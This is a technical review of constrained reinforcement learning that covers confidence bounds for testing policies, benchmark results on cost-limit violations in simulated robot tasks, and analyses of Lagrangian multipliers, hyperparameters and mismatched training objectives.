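Testing a finished policy requires neither an accurate critic nor a model of the dynamics. If the policy fails with probability p in each independent episode, it completes n episodes without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n when no failures occur. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the bound is about 0.03%. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million episodes without a failure.

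The bound applies only to the tested conditions, so it may not hold for new starting states, different weather or a worn motor. If the test runs in a simulator, whether the bound holds for the real system also depends on how closely the simulator matches it.

The bound also depends on what counts as an independent trial. The 10,000 quadrotor episodes came from ten policies, so they bound the average failure rate of those ten policies at 0.03%. Each policy ran for only 1,000 episodes, which bounds its individual failure rate at 0.3%. For a method without a built-in guarantee, the chance that a new training run produces an unsafe policy may also matter, and ten successful runs only bound that chance at 26%.

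Testing can also check an expected cost. If an episode's cost can range from 0 to 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true mean is at most 12.2 above the average of 10,000 episodes. An observed average of 12.8 or less would then confirm that the expected cost is within a limit of 25. If the costs have a standard deviation of about 30, a normal approximation reduces the margin to about 0.5. Unlike the bounds for a critic, neither margin depends on γ.

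The test episodes must also be separate from those used to choose the policy. Suppose a developer has ten policies that each fail once in 1,000 episodes on average, and tests each for 1,000 episodes. The probability that at least one shows no failures is 99%. Reporting only that policy, with a bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, would overstate the evidence. The developer can test the chosen policy again on new episodes, or use a higher bound, about 0.53% here, that accounts for all ten candidates.

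## How often do trained policies break their cost limits, and why?

In a large benchmark from June 2026, five established constrained methods ended training with a mean cost above the limit in 27 of 120 cases, usually by no more than 10%. Violations in single episodes are much more common. On one navigation task where the goal was zero violations, ten standard methods had a violation in 12% to 85% of episodes.

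Most experiments on why policies break their cost limits point to tuning, noisy estimates, or a training objective that differs from the test criterion. Few point to value updates that fail to contract, because the updates in these methods usually contract.

### One policy, three tests

Safety Gymnasium is a set of simulated robot tasks. In its Point Goal task, a small robot drives to a target and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) trained policies for this task with a new method. The mean cost was 18 per episode, within the usual limit of 25. However, the policies would fail a test that allows no violations, because 32% of episodes had at least one. Those episodes had an average cost of about 56.

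A third test measures cost during training. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to run within a speed limit. One method, P3O, ended with a mean cost of 19.3, below the limit of 25, but its average excess above the limit over the whole of training was more than 25. That is harmless in a simulator but would matter for a physical robot learning by trial and error.

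### Mean cost after training

CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, for 24 settings in total. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method ten times in every setting, for 500 million steps per run, with a limit of 25 on the undiscounted cost of an episode. All but one of the methods build on or resemble PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that ignores cost.

| Method | How it handles cost | Settings over the limit, of 24 | Highest mean cost |
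|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 21 | 1,244.7 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed price of 1 | 12 | 418.0 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 18 | 480.5 |
| PPOLag | Updates a Lagrange multiplier by gradient steps | 1 | 25.3 |
| PPOPID | Updates the multiplier with Stooke and colleagues' controller | 5 | 26.5 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is over the limit | 7 | 29.0 |
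| FOCOPS | Limits each policy change and prices cost | 4 | 32.5 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 10 | 36.3 |

The last five methods account for the 27 cases out of 120. The mean cost was at most 10% over the limit in 21 of those cases, and at most 10% under it in another 27. A working method should produce this clustering, because if a higher cost allows a higher reward, the best policy uses the whole allowance of 25, and small errors then put the trained policy's cost slightly above or below it.

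Many of these differences are too small to measure with ten runs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±5% of the mean on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest. A mean cost of 24.9 counts as safe and 25.3 does not, even though the difference is within the margin of error. Counting the settings over the limit therefore exaggerates the differences between the five methods.

A low cost can also mean that a policy has learned nothing. At the highest level of the Spider Lift task, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping four feet off the ground. All five methods kept the mean cost at or below 1.6, but none earned a reward above 0.1. In three other settings even PPO met the limit, so meeting it there is weak evidence that a method can control cost.

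Harder levels mainly reduced reward. The five methods exceeded the limit in 8 of 40 cases at the first level, 10 at the second and 9 at the third. Over the same levels, PPOLag's reward on CRAX's own version of Point Goal fell from 34.3 to 7.0. PPOLag has the best safety record in the table, but it often gave up more reward than necessary. At the second level of Point Goal, it earned 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6.

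### Episodes with any violation

Wagner and colleagues compared their method with ten others on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, choosing the hardest level for navigation. They set the cost limit to 0 and did five runs of 20 million steps each. The table gives the share of episodes with at least one violation for their method and four of the others. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag are Lagrangian methods, and CUP projects each policy update back towards the limit.

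| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | CPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 1% | 14% | 19% | 1% | 25% |
| Point Push | 21% | 41% | 22% | 23% | 33% |
| Car Push | 29% | 35% | 11% | 7% | 53% |
| Point Goal | 32% | 53% | 21% | 14% | 85% |
| Car Goal | 34% | 55% | 25% | 18% | 85% |
| Hopper Velocity | 0% | 42% | 40% | 0% | 28% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 2% | 43% | 67% | 1% | 10% |

CPO's mean reward was negative on five of the seven tasks, although it looks safest. In recordings of Car Goal, its policy avoided the area with the hazards and the target. SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on every task, but it had more violations than CPO on several of them.

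To avoid CPO's extreme caution, SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only 75% of the largest cost reduction that a small policy change could achieve, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. On Car Circle, CPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the direction that raises reward, or pointed away from it, while SB-TRPO's were mostly 60° to 70° from that direction.

Wagner and colleagues ran this comparison themselves. They tried several values of SB-TRPO's main setting before choosing one for all tasks, while the other methods used a software library's default settings. Those defaults may not suit a limit of 0, where Slater's condition fails and most convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods do not apply. The Lagrange multiplier also can't fall during training, because a policy can't have less than zero cost, so it stays too high if it rises too far early on.

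### Where a contraction could be missing

These methods evaluate the current policy, usually with a critic, then adjust the policy and any multiplier. None of them runs value iteration on a constrained Bellman operator. For a fixed policy, the exact updates for reward and cost both contract by a factor of γ. Contraction could therefore fail either when a neural network fits the values or in the loop between the policy and the multiplier, which can oscillate.

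PPOLag and PPOPID differ mainly in how they update the multiplier, so comparing them shows the effect of the update rule. At the first level of CRAX, PPOPID had less excess cost during training on every task where either method exceeded the limit. But by the end of training, PPOPID was over the limit in 5 of 24 settings and PPOLag in 1, though never by more than 6%. Damping the oscillation seems to reduce violations during training, but here it did not bring more final policies within the limit.

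Tomilin and colleagues also varied the discount factor γ, which is the contraction factor for policy evaluation. They trained PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS on three tasks with γ at 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995. The mean cost stayed between 21.8 and 26.3 in all 27 combinations and did not rise consistently with γ. Slower contraction therefore did not lead to more violations over this range of γ.

Iterating a contraction also leads to the same fixed point from any starting point, but one experiment suggests that the outcome of these training methods is not always independent of the starting policy. Tomilin and colleagues first trained PPO without a cost limit, then started constrained training from the resulting policy. On the hardest level of a robot-arm task, every constrained method except FOCOPS ended over the limit. However, the constrained stage had only half the usual number of steps, so some of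 these runs may have needed longer.

The driving policy of Carrara and colleagues came from an operator that is not a contraction, but they attributed its breaches of the cost limit to underestimating the cost.

### How sensitive are the results to the multiplier?

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) studied the multiplier separately from its update rule. They did not propose a method of their own. On eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, ten times each. They plotted reward against cost for each task and used the curve to choose a multiplier for each limit. They then compared this fixed multiplier with gradient updates and with a controller, at two limits per task.

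| Multiplier | Mean cost over the limit, of 16 settings |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the chosen value | 7 |
| Gradient updates | 4 |
| Controller | 7 |

Oscillating multipliers cannot fully explain the violations, because a fixed multiplier led to violations as often as the controller did. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient at every update to match the length of the reward gradient. The effective weight on cost was therefore the multiplier times a ratio that changed during training, so the optimization problem changed even in the fixed-multiplier runs.

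The curves help explain why a fixed multiplier is hard to choose. Policies along a straight stretch of a curve have different costs but score equally at the correct multiplier. The curve for Point Button, where a robot must reach and press buttons among hazards, was close to straight. The multiplier chosen for a cost limit of 25 on this task gave a mean cost of only 14.1.

On Half Cheetah Velocity, where a two-legged runner must stay under a speed limit, the fixed multiplier for a cost limit of 400 gave a mean cost of 284, with a standard deviation of 428 between runs. A spread this wide suggests that some runs settled on a fast policy and others on a slow one, as one would expect near a tie between the two. For example, seven runs with a cost of 4 and three with a cost of 937 would produce these figures, though other patterns could too.

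The slope of the curve also changes within a task. For Hopper Velocity, the reward rose steeply with cost up to about 25, more slowly up to 300, and steeply again after that. The best method often changed with the limit, so a method that looks best at 25 may not be best at other limits. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing at several.

Poor tuning probably explains much of the controller's failure to meet cost limits. On Point Goal, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the cost only from 30.8 to 27.5. Spoor and colleagues used a single setting for the controller, with an integral gain of 10⁻⁴. If the cost stays 17.5 above the limit, this gain raises the multiplier by 0.00175 per update, so the multiplier takes about 570 updates to rise by 1. A whole run had only 1,750 rounds of data collection.

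Many individual runs may exceed the limit even when the average over runs meets it. With gradient updates and a limit of 25, policies trained on Hopper Velocity had a mean cost of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 6.2 between runs. If the costs were normally distributed, 47% of runs would produce a policy over the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether users should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

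### Learning rates and other settings

Choosing a multiplier by hand is hard, but a method that updates it can work with a wide range of learning rates. Tomilin and colleagues varied the multiplier's learning rate for PPOLag tenfold, from 3 to 30, on three tasks. The mean cost stayed between 24.5 and 25.2 on two of them, but reached 28.3 at the highest rate on Reacher Reach, the robot-arm task.

Settings unrelated to safety had larger effects. The clip setting limits how far one update can move the policy, and the entropy bonus encourages varied actions.

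| Method and task | Change | Mean cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag, Reacher Reach | Multiplier learning rate 3 → 30 | 24.0 → 28.3 | 56.8 → 40.6 |
| PPOLag, Reacher Reach | Entropy bonus 0.005 → 0 | 25.6 → 32.0 | 38.0 → 11.8 |
| PPOLag, Point Push | Clip setting 0.3 → 0.1 | 24.6 → 24.9 | 25.3 → 81.2 |
| PPOPID, Point Goal | Proportional gain 10 → 1 | 25.1 → 28.3 | 34.6 → 34.8 |
| P3O, Reacher Reach | Policy learning rate 0.0005 → 0.0001 | 32.2 → 49.8 | 28.9 → 61.0 |

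Each figure averages only three runs, so small differences are unreliable. But changing the clip setting more than tripled PPOLag's reward on Point Push with almost no change in cost, and PPOLag overtook FOCOPS on that task. A ranking based on default settings may therefore depend more on those settings than on the methods themselves.

PPOSauté depended most on how it was configured. It exceeded the cost limit in 18 of 24 settings. Its operator is a contraction for any finite penalty on breaking the budget, so a lack of contraction cannot be the reason. The main tests used a penalty of only 1 per step. Raising it to 20 on Point Goal cut the mean cost from 93.6 to 12.2, but the reward fell from 34.6 to −11.2. At a penalty of 5, the cost was still 92.8. A penalty large enough to enforce the budget can therefore prevent the policy from learning the task.

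### Multipliers that vary by state

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state. If a limit must hold separately from every starting state, each state needs its own multiplier, and with continuous states a neural network has to represent them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that using a network makes oscillation worse, because a change meant for one state also affects similar states.

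Suppose a network with one parameter w assigns multiplier w to state 1 and 2w to state 2. The policy exceeds its cost limit by 1 in state 1 and is below it by 1 in state 2. With a step size of 0.1, separate multipliers would rise by 0.1 in state 1 and fall by 0.1 in state 2. A gradient step on w instead weights the two differences, +1 and −1, by 1 and 2 and then averages them, so w falls by 0.05. The multiplier in state 1 therefore falls even though the policy is breaking the limit there.

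Zhang and colleagues add the quadratic penalty of the augmented Lagrangian method. They also calculate what each state's multiplier should be after the update and train the network to predict these targets. In the example, the least-squares fit to the targets lowers w by 0.02 instead of 0.05. The smaller decrease is less harmful but still wrong for state 1, because one parameter cannot raise one multiplier and lower the other.

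The method was tested on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 4 million steps each. A multiplier network with ordinary gradient updates oscillated strongly and lost reward. Replacing only the training on targets with gradient updates, while keeping the quadratic penalty, increased the oscillations and worsened the results.

This is good evidence that the multiplier update can cause instability. The operator that evaluates cost is a γ-contraction in both versions, so the instability must come from the policy–multiplier loop and the network's approximation. The reason the new update works is less clear. Wherever a target is above zero, the first training step towards it points in the same direction as an ordinary gradient step, so the benefit must come from the later steps, from setting negative targets to zero, or from the size of the steps.

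The results come from the method's own developers, who report learning curves but no table of violation rates. The short training runs may also have disadvantaged some of the competing methods. Wagner and colleagues trained for five times as many steps, and Spoor and colleagues for almost nine times as many. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence, but their proof assumes that reward is a concave function of the policy and cost a convex one, which is not true in general.

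### When the objective differs from the test

A policy can solve its training problem perfectly and still break the cost limit when tested. Wagner and colleagues showed this for four existing methods by changing only the cost limit, from 0 to 15. RCPO is a Lagrangian method, and C-TRPO is a variant of CPO. The table gives the share of episodes with a violation at each limit.

| Method | Car Circle | Point Goal | Swimmer Velocity |
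|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 19% → 56% | 21% → 18% | 67% → 100% |
| CPO | 1% → 46% | 14% → 31% | 1% → 99.9% |
| RCPO | 10% → 39% | 15% → 29% | 33% → 100% |
| C-TRPO | 3% → 31% | 12% → 34% | 3% → 99% |

On Swimmer Velocity, where the robot must stay within a speed limit, almost every episode now had a violation. The policies' objective allowed these violations. This is the clearest case of a mismatched objective, because the algorithm, the network and the task all stayed the same.

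Wagner and colleagues conclude that the higher limit brought little extra reward on the easier tasks, including Car Circle, but their results for CPO and C-TRPO on that task do not support this. Even when only violation-free episodes count, CPO's average reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11.

A mismatch can also arise when a method replaces the limit with a different measure of safety. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) treats each violation as a chance that the run ends. A violation of size c multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by exp(−kc), where k is a positive constant. The effective discount factor never exceeds γ, so the update for a fixed policy is still a γ-contraction.

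This objective measures survival, E[exp(−kG)], where G is the accumulated cost, but policies with the same survival can have very different mean costs. For example, with k = 0.05, a policy that has a cost of 0 or 20 with equal probability has a survival of 0.684 and a mean cost of 10. A policy that has a cost of 0 with probability 0.684 and 1,000 otherwise has the same survival but a mean cost of 316. Entropic risk gives very bad outcomes extra weight, whereas under this objective a cost of 1,000 counts for hardly more than a cost of 100.

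Milosevic and colleagues show that the two measures agree if the accumulated cost has an exponential distribution. They tested two versions of their method on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with a mean-cost limit of 25. On Car Button, where the distribution did not have this form, one version with a fixed k either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward. On Point Goal, neither version met the limit after a million steps, but one did after 3 million, with a mean cost of 23.3 ± 11.4. The Car Button result fits the predicted mismatch, while the Point Goal result also suggests that training was unfinished.

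### Training on discounted cost

Another common mismatch is to limit the discounted cost in training but measure the undiscounted cost in testing. At γ = 0.99, a policy with a constant cost per step over 1,000 steps could meet its training limit exactly and incur ten times the permitted cost in testing.

The experiments in CRAX suggest that this mismatch can be severe but is easy to avoid. PPOLag and PPOPID use discounted values to improve the policy, but they update the multiplier by comparing the cost per step with 25 divided by the length of the episode, which amounts to using the undiscounted limit. This would explain why changing γ between 0.95 and 0.995 made so little difference to their costs.

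PPOSauté updates its remaining budget with a separate discount factor. If the policy incurs no cost, this budget doubles about every 14 steps with a factor of 0.95, every 69 steps with 0.99 and every 693 steps with 0.999. The table shows the mean cost over three runs for each factor.

| Budget discount factor | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99.8 | 84.5 | 102.2 |
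| 0.99 | 93.6 | 48.4 | 12.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 11.4 |

At a discount factor of 0.95, the policies ignored the limit on all three tasks. At 0.999 they met it, but earned slightly negative rewards on Point Goal and Point Push. The sweep changed only the discounting of the budget, so discounting alone can determine whether a policy meets an undiscounted limit. The sweep covers a single method with a weak penalty, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

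### Errors in critics and gradients

Wagner and colleagues compared two versions of SB-TRPO, one that estimates the effect of each action from complete observed episodes and one that uses a learned critic. With the same settings, the version with the critic had violations in 60% of Car Goal episodes, and the version without it had violations in 34%. On Point Goal, the figures were 49% and 32%.

The critic version also earned much more reward, which weakens this evidence against it. When Wagner and colleagues raised the required share of the possible cost reduction from 75% to 80%, violations fell to 38% and 31% on the two tasks, and most of the extra reward disappeared. On these tasks, the critic had mainly traded safety for reward. The experiment does not show whether the critic's cost estimates were biased.

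Without a critic, many episodes still had violations. Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact version of SB-TRPO's update converges to zero cost in any process with finitely many states and actions where zero cost is achievable. Their implementation replaces the objectives with linear approximations and estimates gradients from a limited number of episodes. The linear approximation predicted cost reductions accurately when they checked it on the same data, so noisy gradients are a more likely cause of the violations.

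Rare violations make this noise worse. On the Goal and Push tasks, the robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so a near miss gives no warning. Some runs may also have stopped too early. On a related task, SB-TRPO's reward and safety were both still improving when Wagner and colleagues extended training by 125%.

Policies in CRAX were more likely to break their cost limits when they learned from camera images instead of sensor readings. Tomilin and colleagues trained four methods on three tasks with each kind of input. Using images also lowered the reward and widened the spread between runs. One possible reason is that images make the approximation problem harder, but a single image also leaves out information such as speed, and the image-based policies used different networks. On the other five tasks, no method learned anything useful from images.

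### A non-convex Lagrangian

In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (February 2026) traced the instability to the shape of the learned Lagrangian. They study diffusion policies, which start from a random action and refine it step by step. The Lagrangian guides the refinement by combining each action's estimated reward and cost. Neural networks produce both estimates, so the combined surface can have many misleading peaks and valleys.

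Inaccurate cost estimates cause a second problem because they also determine the multiplier. A wrong multiplier distorts the surface, which changes the policy's actions and therefore the data used for the next cost estimates. Cheng and colleagues' explanation thus combines approximation error with an unstable loop, and does not involve a missing contraction in the exact Bellman operator.

They address this with a quadratic penalty that adds curvature near the cost limit. For a small mobile robot after 100 training episodes, the surface with the penalty is visibly smoother than the one without it. This comparison does not show how many violations the rougher surface causes, or how much of the roughness comes from the cost critic.

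The penalty may make training more stable by smoothing the surface, but it can also lead to a policy that differs from the solution of the original constrained problem. Cheng and colleagues state that, at the optimal multiplier, the penalty leaves the probabilities of all actions unchanged. This is true only if the added term is the same for every action. If the multiplier, the penalty weight and the policy's temperature (which sets how random it is) are all 1, an action with an estimated cost 1 above the limit has a penalty of 1.5 instead of 1. The extra 0.5 lowers its probability relative to that of an action exactly at the limit by 39%.
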